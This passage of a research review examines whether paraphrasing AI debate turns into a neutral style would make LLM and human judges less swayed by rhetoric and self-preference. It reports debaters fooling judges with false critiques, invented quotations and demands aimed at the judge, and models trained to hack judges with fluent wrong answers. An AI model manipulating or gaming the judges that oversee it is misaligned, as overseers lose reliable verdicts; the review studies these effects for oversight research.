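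The shift towards the side with the trick was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate tricks run from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, and none is statistically significant alone. It is hard to say how much of the shift came from style, because padding added a supporting reason, anchoring moved information around, and a fallacy is a fault in the reasoning. Only the jargon was mostly a matter of wording, and its estimate is 7.2 points (−3.9 to 17.8). The experiment therefore does not establish that wording alone can move human judges. The researchers also kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so an average trick might have a smaller effect.

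Many participants explained their verdicts in writing. Of the 196 explanations from debates that contained a trick, 121 (62%) came from people who had sided with the debater using it. That is about 12 points more than the roughly 50% expected if the tricks had no effect. People who said they had relied on physical evidence did no better, as 31 of 45 (69%) chose the side with the trick.

The tricks did not make the judges less accurate overall. By Liu and colleagues' counts, 37 of 72 participants were right in the debates without tricks (51%), and 153 of 297 in the debates with them (52%). The true side and the false side were given the tricks equally often, so the gains and losses cancelled out. More importantly, the judges were close to guessing even without tricks. Removing style from a debate makes the verdict depend more on content, which raises accuracy only if the judge can assess the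 content better than chance. A paraphraser would probably have made these verdicts less open to manipulation without making them more accurate on average.

Warning judges about rhetoric may not be enough, because few of them noticed it. About 55% of participants reported bias in debates that contained a trick, but so did 49% in debates that contained none. Only 30% correctly identified the side using the trick. Those participants chose that side less often than the others did (48% versus 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. These results partly support changing the text itself instead of relying on judges to discount the rhetoric.

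Judges' accuracy varied more with speaking order than with any of the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were easier. If the effect is real, paraphrasing would not change it.

Carro and colleagues ran debates about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Other people instead questioned a single AI expert, which was assigned the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When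 several people's verdicts were pooled by majority vote, debate raised accuracy more, from 43.1% to 62.5%, and pooling also requires no change to the text.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides under the same word limit, so the two sides probably differed much less in style than separately trained debaters might. Among the AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not quite statistically significant, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A difference in style between the sides is unlikely to have caused these drops. But Carro and colleagues did not test the cause, and a confident tone on both sides could still lead a judge to abandon a correct answer it already had.

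### Judges who don't check

Some judges fail because they don't test what they read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave programming problems and visual puzzles to five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. A proposer offered a solution, and a critic, which could agree or disagree, commented on it. For comparison, the judge also read the proposer's argument for its solution without a critic. The researchers scored the judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so it could not score well by approving everything.

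Adding the critic improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to verify. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and found that these judges had done their own checking in at least 78% of them.

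In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge treated the critique as testimony and summarised it. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution in 67% to 82% of reviewed cases without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16% to 31% with one. So having a critic seems to have made it check less. The critics in these pairs were also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of a weak critic and a passive judge.

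A neutral style may not help a passive judge, which could summarise a calm critique as readily as an emotional one. The exact house style could still matter. "Side B argues that the program is wrong" sounds like testimony, whereas "The program returns 7 for an empty list and should return 0" gives the judge something to test. A paraphraser could put the testable claim first whenever the debater has made one, but no one seems to have studied whether this makes judges check more.

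Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added almost nothing. In the successful pairs, verdicts based on the critic's opening statement alone matched those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which adds mathematics to the programming and logic tasks, likewise found no benefit from rebuttals. But Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal round raised accuracy further in its selection experiment, on ten programming problems. If one critique is usually enough, the paraphraser has fewer chances to introduce errors. If each turn had a 2% risk of a serious error, about 4% of two-turn debates would contain at least one, compared with 18% of ten-turn debates.

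A judge can also miss an error that is plainly visible in the answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic problems against AI judges, without any debate. In one solution, a model correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge several times its size accepted the answer. With a smaller judge, training raised the approval rate of one model's answers from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, likewise found that a judge's verdict on an answer it has been shown is not a reliable sign of whether the answer is correct.

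These wrong answers were not unusually long or emphatic. In the one setup for which Wang gives lengths, answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens (word fragments), while the others averaged 183. A paraphraser would leave "5 + 8 + 28 = 31" unchanged because it would treat the equation as a protected span.

### Sorting the errors

The table sorts the errors according to whether a house style would remove what caused them.

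| Would a house style remove the cause? | What misled the judge | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Greater length or padding | Kenton and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Yes | Bold type, capitals and an authoritative tone | Kenton and colleagues |
| Yes | Harsh, emotive wording | Wells and colleagues |
| Yes, apart from necessary terms | Jargon | Liu and colleagues |
| Perhaps | Comments in the voice of the judge or critic | Kenton and colleagues |
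| Perhaps | Demands addressed to the judge | Kenton and colleagues |
| No | False but plausible critiques | Wells and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues |
| No | Invented quotations | Kenton and colleagues |
| No | Skipped steps and quibbles about the question | Kenton and colleagues |
| No | Fluent solutions with a wrong step | Wang |
| No | Fallacies and anchoring | Liu and colleagues |
| No | Speaking order or a reversal in the last turn | Liu and colleagues; Wells and colleagues |
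| No | The judge's own failure to check | Elasky and colleagues |

Comments that a debater writes in the judge's voice are hard to paraphrase because they are partly style and partly content. A paraphraser following a house style that bans remarks about the judge or the verdict would delete "The judge is convinced". But one told to preserve every claim might write "The judge finds the solution convincing", which looks more credible from a neutral source than from the debater. It might also mistake a fake critic's comment for a real one. Putting the debater's name on every rewritten turn would help, and so would a program that flags any mention of the judge. Text written to sway the judge may also sway the paraphraser, which reads it first.

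Invented quotations would survive paraphrasing, and the rule that protects quotations would guarantee that the judge sees them word for word. But a program can easily catch them by searching the opponent's earlier turns for the quoted words, as Anthropic's program did with quotations from stories.

Truthful evidence can mislead too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge may verify a true claim and still accept an interpretation that the debater chose for strategic reasons. Liu and colleagues had both sides open with true facts, but each side chose facts that favoured its own case. A paraphraser that restored the missing facts would be arguing for the other side, so it has to leave this kind of framing in place, and the opponent has to answer it.

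None of these studies counted what share of wrong verdicts each cause produced, so the longer list of errors that a house style would leave in place does not show that most errors are of that kind. Several causes also often appeared together. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, for example, the spurious critiques combined a false claim with harsh repetition. A paraphraser would keep "the solution is incomplete" but say it once and calmly, which might make it easier for the judge to dismiss.

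This would be easy to test, because Wells and colleagues published full transcripts of debates on 20 questions at six stages of training, and their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is publicly available. A researcher could paraphrase the transcripts, run the same judge on both versions, and count how many correct solutions it stopped rejecting. Running the judge on the transcripts without the critic's turns would show how many of the wrongful rejections the critiques caused.

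## Experiments that restyle answers before a model judges them

Several teams have rewritten single answers, though not debate turns, without meaning to change their content, then checked whether a model judge still reached the same verdict. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias in terms of such rewrites. Let s(x) be the judge's score for an input x, and let T be a rewrite that keeps the facts and the logic. An unbiased judge satisfies

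E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where E stands for the average. A paraphraser with perfect fidelity would be one such T. If scores change after the rewrite, the judge was reacting to style. The change alone does not show that the new verdicts are more accurate, and to find that out researchers need questions with known answers.

### How strongly style sways model judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. The judges could choose either answer or call a tie. Soumik scored style bias as the share of pairs in which a judge preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose, so a judge with no preference scores 0 and one that always picks Markdown scores 1. Four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10.

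People seem to care less about formatting than most of the model judges do. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for longer text | Accuracy on misleading pairs | Accuracy when told to reason first |
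|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 73.4% | 76.4% |

The two answers had the same content, so a judge that did not call a tie had little except style to go on. A score of 0.76 therefore does not mean that style decides 76% of verdicts in practice. The misleading pairs in the table are closer to a debate in which the wrong side is more polished. They come from LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficial appeal. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for Markdown but also the highest accuracy on these pairs. LLMBar doesn't test Markdown specifically, but the result suggests that a judge can use formatting to choose between equal answers and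 still judge by content when the answers differ.

Soumik recommended stripping formatting before judging but tested only changes to the judge's instructions and ways of combining several verdicts. Telling the judge to reason step by step lowered the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's accuracy on the misleading pairs by 13 percentage points. This is easier than paraphrasing, but it left much of the bias in place. A longer prompt that added a scoring rubric raised Claude's preference for Markdown slightly, to 0.73.

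These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Soumik also did not vary the confidence or formality of the writing, which matter more for debate than headings do.

### Rewriting solutions that a judge had misgraded

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a standard format helps judges grade mathematics. Experts marked 224 high-school students' exam solutions step by step, and four model judges then marked the same solutions. The two best judges, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro, were off by two points or more on 26.3% and 28.7% of them. When a second person marked 50 of the solutions, none of the marks differed from the first expert's by that much.

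The judges did better when the solutions to the same problems were written by language models rather than students. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of serious errors on the model-written solutions was 12.8%. Students write less tidily than models, so style was a plausible explanation for the difference.

Mao and colleagues took 72 solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote each in a standard format without changing its logic. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them (88.9%) and gave the correct mark to only two.

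Even the small improvement may have nothing to do with style. The judge had misgraded all 72 solutions before they were rewritten. If its marks vary from run to run, it would probably have come closer to the correct mark on a few of them at a second attempt, even with the text unchanged. The experiment also left out solutions that the judge had graded correctly, so it cannot show how many correct marks a rewrite would make wrong.

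Mao and colleagues classified 64 serious errors by Gemini 3 Pro according to their cause. In 26 cases, the judge was wrong about how serious a mistake was, often because it gave credit for work that followed a wrong calculation. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Only 18 involved unusual formatting or skipped steps, and a faithful paraphraser couldn't fill in the skipped steps.

The students were not trying to persuade anyone, so their solutions contained little rhetoric for a rewrite to remove. The style of a debater trained to win might do much more harm. But the result fits what Wang found with arithmetic, where wrong steps fooled judges who could see them, even without a persuasive tone.

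### Whether a judge knows its own writing

A judge can also favour an answer because of who wrote it. Researchers have often explained self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text, by self-recognition, its ability to identify that text. If a judge favours text it recognises as its own, rewriting the text should reduce the bias by hiding the author.

The evidence that models can recognise their own text is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two conflicting results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models can do this to some extent, and that the ability correlates with self-preference. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found that models chose the answer they considered best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models had written a text did little better than chance.

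A model may still react to its own text without being able to name the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that, when five models read responses from the whole group, each was least uncertain about the next word in its own responses. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Larger judges may therefore find their own writing more familiar, which could sway their verdicts even if they never identify the author.

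### Synonym swaps and judge paraphrasing

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by changing the wording of answers. They took questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words and four choices per question. Five models each picked a choice and wrote a short reason for it. The same models then read the passage and judged which of two of these answers was correct. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, showed each pair in both orders, and discarded verdicts that depended on the order.

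They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, because self-preference is harmful there. The three larger judges were more accurate overall but did much worse in these cases. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 ruled that it beat the other models in 73% of comparisons, but the true figure was 66%.

Mahbub and Feng used a separate prompt to ask each judge which of the two answers it had written. In the harmful cases, the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference was 0.63. This fits the idea that judges favour answers they recognise as their own. But the correlation could also arise if judges that cannot identify their own answer claim the one they rate higher, as the models in Davidson and colleagues' test seem to have done.

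Mahbub and Feng then had an outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognizing their own answers and more accurate in the harmful cases. Accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points for four additional judges, including Mistral Small, which went from 26.8% to 33.5%. The swaps did not noticeably damage the answers. Human raters compared 500 originals with their altered versions and found them equal in quality. Judges also reacted more strongly to swaps in their own answers than to swaps in other models' answers.

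A judge that favours itself less will also reject some of its own correct answers, so the gain across all verdicts was smaller. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B), and fell for three, by up to 2.8 points (DeepSeek-V3).

Although substituting two synonyms helped, a full rewrite had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers would read as if the judge had written them. The judges became better at identifying their own answer, and they preferred it more often when it was wrong.

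Mahbub and Feng argue that a judge can favour an answer because its style is familiar or because the judge agrees with its content. Once both answers have the same style, the judge picks the one it agrees with, which is naturally its own. They call this shared belief.

To set a judge's earlier opinion against the influence of its own writing, the researchers had the judge write a reason for its competitor's correct choice and the competitor write a reason for the judge's wrong one. The three larger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice when it came with their own reasoning, so their own writing could outweigh their earlier opinion. The smaller judges tended to follow the competitor's reasoning, which now supported their original mistake.

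Shared belief explains why self-preference survived the paraphrasing. It explains less well why self-preference grew, because the judge held the same belief before the rewrite. The paraphrase may have weakened the competitor's answer, since a model that got a question wrong is likely to struggle to restate the reasons for the right answer. Mahbub and Feng concentrated their quality checks on the synonym swaps, so they could have missed this.

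The experiment gives a reason not to use the judge's own model as the paraphraser. It does not show that putting both answers in a shared style would fail, because the judge did the rewriting and rewrote only one answer. Mahbub and Feng say they did not explore altering both answers.

They also tested programming problems. An outside model rewrote the judges' own solutions in a different coding style without changing their output on any test. Across 12 pairings of a judge with a competitor, the judge's accuracy on the harmful cases rose in eight and stayed the same in four. When Llama 3.3 70B judged its own wrong solutions against correct ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its self-recognition rate barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. The samples are small, but restyling seems to have helped in this pairing without making the judge worse at recognising its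 own code.

### How much self-preference survives a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that studies of this kind count a judge's confusion as self-preference. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds the question hard, so a wrong answer from any model might fool it. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

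For a question x, let p_own(x) be the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over a better one. Let p_other(x) be the probability that it votes for the other model's wrong answer over that same better one. The difference is

d(x) = p_own(x) − p_other(x).

The average of d(x) over many questions is the self-preference that remains after allowing for how easily the judge goes wrong on them.

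Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to Mahbub and Feng's QuALITY set-up. It reduced Llama 4 Scout's apparent self-preference from 35.3%, the average vote Scout gave its own wrong answers, to 6.5 points. This implies that Scout gave other models' wrong answers an average vote of about 28.8%. The results for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were −6.5 and −7.6 points, so these judges gave other models' wrong answers a higher average vote than their own.

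Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier lines of research, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The abstract instead applies this figure to results that stayed statistically significant, but the introduction and conclusion both describe it as the share the control explains.

Some larger judges kept much more of their self-preference. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B kept 19.3 points and Llama 3.3 70B kept 23.3. On programming problems from the same collection that Mahbub and Feng used, the two Llama judges in their code test kept 6.5 and 9.0 points. Roytburg and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick on QuALITY, so it is unclear how much of these larger judges' self-preference would remain.

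The control lowers the effect that can be expected from a paraphraser, because hiding the author does not help a judge that cannot tell which answer is right. For Scout on QuALITY, hiding the author could remove at most about 6.5 of the 35.3 points. This remainder is still the part most relevant to paraphrasing. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's. A judge should agree equally with two answers that make the same mistake, so shared belief is unlikely to explain the remainder, but wording or details of the reasoning might.

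Llama 3.1 8B gained the most overall accuracy from synonym swaps, yet it is one of the two judges that showed no self-preference on QuALITY in the control. For that judge at least, the swaps must have helped for some reason other than hiding a favoured author.

### Rewriting both answers with an outside model

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a shared house style. For each everyday request, an outside model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote answers from two different models in the same style. One of those two models then judged the pair. To allow for real differences in quality, Chen and colleagues compared how often the judge preferred its own answer with how often a panel of other models preferred that answer.

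Before the rewrite, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, and Llama 3.1 70B 3.3 points more often. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an "attractive" style, the gaps fell to 7.2 and 1.4 points. The rewrite removed more than half of the measured bias in each judge, and Chen and colleagues saw improvement in other models too.

This is encouraging for the protocol, because the bias fell when an outside model rewrote both sides. But Chen and colleagues tried only attractive and humorous styles, and neither is neutral. The two Llama judges were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. A much stronger model did the rewriting and may have repaired faults in the weaker answers, which would have narrowed the difference between the answers. Chen and colleagues checked that the rewriting changed meaning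 very little, but a small repair can matter when two answers are close.

The experiment also cannot show that the verdicts became more accurate, because it measured them against the panel's majority vote, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs. A researcher could test accuracy by having an outside paraphraser rewrite both answers in each of Mahbub and Feng's QuALITY pairs in one neutral style. The test would include pairs in which the judge's own answer is correct and apply Roytburg and colleagues' control to the originals and the rewrites.

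### Favouring text from a related model

Judges can also favour text written by related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers from those families, with no model judging its own text.

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by comparing how much different judges supported the same answers. Checking only whether Qwen judges favoured Qwen answers over the rest would not have shown family preference, because Qwen wrote the best answers and every judge favoured them. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was positive in all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

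Judges may prefer answers from their own model family partly because that text is more predictable to them. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in its own family's answers as to each fragment in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell by 61%. They treat this figure as descriptive because it does not prove that familiar wording caused the preference.

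Predictability could explain how restyling helps a judge that doesn't recognise its own work. If one model writes the final text of both sides, the judge should find both about equally familiar. But the reasoning can still be unfamiliar even when the wording is not. Mao and colleagues used a small language model to measure how predictable students' mistaken steps were, and rewriting the steps in a standard style made them even less predictable.

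Predictability doesn't fully explain judges' preferences. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness or Fluency?* that most judges prefer answers in English to answers in other languages. This preference was only weakly linked to how predictable the text was, and some of it remained even when two answers were equally predictable.

In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the order of the answers was a larger problem than model family. When the two answers were swapped, the judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases. To correct for this, overseers would have to run each comparison in both orders.

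### Names and labels

Removing names takes much less work than paraphrasing and cannot change an argument's meaning. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested how much removing names helps with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which answer.

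On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it. All eight judges favoured their own answers. Putting the models' names on the answers to 200 of the questions reduced the bias by about 0.09 positions. In simulated consultations with patients, where the names were again hidden, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

Hiding names therefore left most of the bias in place. Because all the judges ranked the same answer, a model would not appear biased on this measure just because it writes better answers. But the measure cannot separate the effect of style from that of shared belief. A judge may rank its own answer highly because the answer recommends the treatment the judge would choose, and a faithful paraphraser has to keep that recommendation.

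A label that says "yours" affects judges more than a model's name does. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rated one another's choices. The models wrote no new text, so their choices carried no writing style. Without labels, the judges' preference for their own choices disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

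Chae and colleagues then labelled some choices as the judge's own and others as another language model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, whichever model had made the choice. A judge may not connect a product name with itself, which could explain why the names in the medical experiment had so little effect.

Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite 90 research proposals in a common style before a model judged them. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own still raised its overall rating by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The true author made no measurable difference. However, the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge rated about equally without labels, so the lack of a difference does not show that restyling removed a bias based on who wrote the proposal.

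Content can also reveal an author. A simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection of story elements with 50.7% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. Even a perfect paraphraser would leave such clues, because it has to keep the debater's choice of points. The judges showed no sign of using these clues in the test without labels.

In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024), AI advocates argue for two competing answers, and the system anonymises their arguments but does not restyle them before a judge and a panel of jurors read them. With five jurors and one round of argument, D3 agreed with human preferences 85.1% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 72.5% for a single judge. Harrasse and colleagues traced this gain to the number of jurors and the different characters they played, and did not measure the effect of anonymity.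 In the main experiments GPT-4 Turbo played every role, so there was no difference between the advocates' models for anonymity to hide.

### What paraphrasing adds to removing names

Removing the most striking style effect in these experiments, the preference for Markdown, does not require a paraphraser. A short program can delete headings and bold type without changing any claims. A paraphraser is worth its risks only if it also reduces the influence of wording, and there is less evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues cut self-preference by more than half in two judges, and synonym swaps improved accuracy by a few points in harmful cases. Neither experiment used a neutral house style.

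Much of this evidence concerns judges that favour one author over another. But in many debates, including those in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues, the same model argues both sides, so a judge that likes that model's writing would have no reason to favour either side. Hiding authorship matters more when models from different developers debate, or when the judge is closely related to only one of the debaters.

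When one model plays both sides, the sides differ in style mostly because each role has learned its own way to win, such as the emphatic critiques in Kenton and colleagues' runs. A paraphraser could remove that emphasis, but removing names would not. None of the experiments here rewrote text from a model trained to persuade its judge, so their results may underestimate the effect of paraphrasing in debates between such models.

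## Style transfer benchmarks and comparisons with human editors

Researchers were studying text style transfer well before today's language models. The task is to change a text's style, for example from informal to formal or from abusive to polite, while keeping its content. A paraphraser with a house style does the same task, so style transfer benchmarks give some idea of how much style a rewrite removes and how much meaning it loses.

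*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) separated style transfer from attribute transfer, which changes part of the meaning, such as by turning a negative review into a positive one. Expressions of confidence are hard to place in either category, because a debater's "probably" is part of the claim even though it may look like style.

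### Three measures and a joint score

Researchers usually score rewrites on three measures. Style strength is how well the new text fits the target style, and a trained classifier usually scores this. Content preservation is how much of the original meaning survives. Researchers often estimate it from shared words or from the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Fluency is how grammatical and natural the new text is.

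A system can score reasonably well on each measure without producing a single usable rewrite. In this invented example, two paraphrasers each rewrite four sentences:

| Paraphraser | Result | Style | Content | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two sentences copied unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | Two replaced by unrelated neutral sentences | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
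| B | Two sentences rewritten well | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Two given a new meaning in the old style | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two have the same average on every measure, but only B ever wrote a sentence that was both neutral and faithful. The joint score J picks up the difference because it multiplies the measures for each sentence x before averaging over all n sentences:

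J = (1/n) Σ style(x) · content(x) · fluency(x).

Krishna and colleagues built a system that, much like paraphraser A, either copied its input or returned a random sentence in the target style. On a formality transfer test, it scored 58.9 when they averaged each measure separately and then combined the averages, while two leading systems scored 58.7 and 58.5. On the joint score, which combines the measures for each sentence before averaging, it scored 7.3 and the other two scored 20.0 and 18.6. Only three of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed had combined the measures sentence by sentence.

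The joint score still depends on a good measure of content. The bad rewrite of the footbridge argument left out "unless the river rises above the lower anchor", but it is fluent and neutral and shares most of its words with the original, so a measure based on shared words would give it a high score.

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) used 500 rewrites to test whether content measures track meaning rather than wording. Each original had a heavy rewrite that kept the meaning and a light one with a deliberate error. In one light rewrite, China's president had lunch with the Brazilian first lady instead of the Brazilian president. Embedding similarity had almost no correlation with human ratings of content (0.01), and BLEU, a measure of word overlap, had a slightly negative one (−0.17). The language model Llama 3 70B, which was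 told the intended style before rating content, reached 0.82. The better similarity measures had done about as well as Llama on the ordinary outputs of earlier systems, so those tests had not revealed the problem.

### Paraphrasing as a way to remove style

In Krishna and colleagues' system, one model paraphrased a sentence to strip out its style, and a second model rewrote the paraphrase in the target style. The first step is close to what a debate paraphraser does.

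A classifier trained to recognise eleven styles, including Shakespeare, tweets and the Bible, identified the right style for 88.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of the paraphrases. After it was retrained on paraphrased text, it got 65.8% right. Some of this may reflect subject matter, since tweets and Bible verses cover different topics, but a good deal of style probably survived the paraphrasing. The higher figure is the better guide for debate, because training gives debaters many chances to discover which cues still reach the judge.

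A paraphraser that reworded less kept more of the original style, and the retrained classifier got 72.3% right. In the formality test, this paraphraser raised the content score from 72.5 to 79.5 but lowered style accuracy from 67.7% to 61.2%. Instructing a paraphraser to stay close to the debater's wording would probably also preserve more content but remove less style.

The paraphraser sometimes dropped important words, turning a machine "made of little straws of carbon" into one made of straw. The paraphraser was built on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and current models should make far fewer mistakes this crude.

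### Recent results on detoxification and imitation

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which systems rewrote abusive comments politely in 15 languages. In the nine languages with training data, human rewrites had an average joint score of 0.854, compared with 0.685 for the best system. But the score favors the human rewrites because it partly measures similarity to them.

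When a language model did the scoring instead, several systems scored higher than the human rewrites in English. OpenAI's o3-mini, given a plain prompt, tied for first with 0.893, while the human rewrites got 0.846. Under the first scoring method, o3-mini had ranked below an older model trained for the task. Whether models now match people at detoxification therefore depends heavily on how researchers score it.

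Human ratings don't fully settle this either. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with native speakers' ratings of 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems. In all nine languages, two newer versions of the joint score agreed with the human ratings better than an older version did. For content alone, a measure based on embedding similarity matched human ratings better than prompted language models did in six languages, which seems to contradict Pauli and colleagues. This is probably because detoxification often requires changing only a few words, so a large change is usually a mistake, whereas a debate paraphraser may have to reword nearly everything.

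The competition's data also left out many of the hardest cases. Before people rewrote the French comments, a language model removed those it classified as impossible to make polite without changing their content. This removed about half of the most toxic comments from one data source. The Japanese annotator considered 3,488 sentences and rewrote 600, rejecting most of the others because the whole sentence was toxic. A debate paraphraser has to rewrite every turn, including those whose tone and content are hard to separate.

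Style and content are hard to separate, even in the finished French rewrites, which were all written by a human expert. A language model rated only 10.8% of them as having the "same content". It rated most of the rest as slightly changed in tone or reduced in emotional intensity, and only 3.3% as losing content. A rewrite can therefore score lower on this kind of scale for making a change its author intended.

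Current models are not especially good at imitating a particular author. In a human evaluation in *HyperStyler* (2026), annotators judged GPT-5.4's rewrite to be closer than the original to the target author's style only 47% of the time. A specialised system reached 61%, and its content rating was almost the same as GPT-5.4's. A neutral house style is probably easier to imitate, since its rules can be written down.

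People often disagree about whether a rewrite has kept the meaning. In *AuthorMix* (2026), agreement between raters was 0.32 for meaning and 0.11 for style, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Pauli and colleagues' raters reached 0.77 for content, but many of the errors they saw were deliberate and fairly obvious. Human raters may therefore catch a wrong name more reliably than a small shift in meaning.

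### GPT-4 compared with Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia provides the closest test of a neutral house style. Under its "neutral point of view" policy, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer nonjudgmental language. The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus (Pryzant et al., 2020) contains passages that editors changed for breaking this policy, each paired with its edited version.

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used these pairs to compare human editors with GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium, which are now several generations old. The models were poor at recognising bias, classifying 58% of passages correctly when guessing would give 50%. Adding Wikipedia's policy to the prompt made no significant difference.

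The models often reacted to a single loaded word. GPT-4 flagged one passage as biased although it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A paraphraser with the same tendency might remove a loaded word that a debater was only reporting.

GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages under four different prompts. Some prompts told it to criticise the passage before revising it, and some told it to change only what was necessary. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of its deletions matched theirs. It changed an average of 13.9 words per passage, not counting very common words, while editors changed 3.8. Editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it deleted. Under the most restrained prompt, 47% of GPT-4's deletions matched the editors', but it removed only 67% of the words they had removed.

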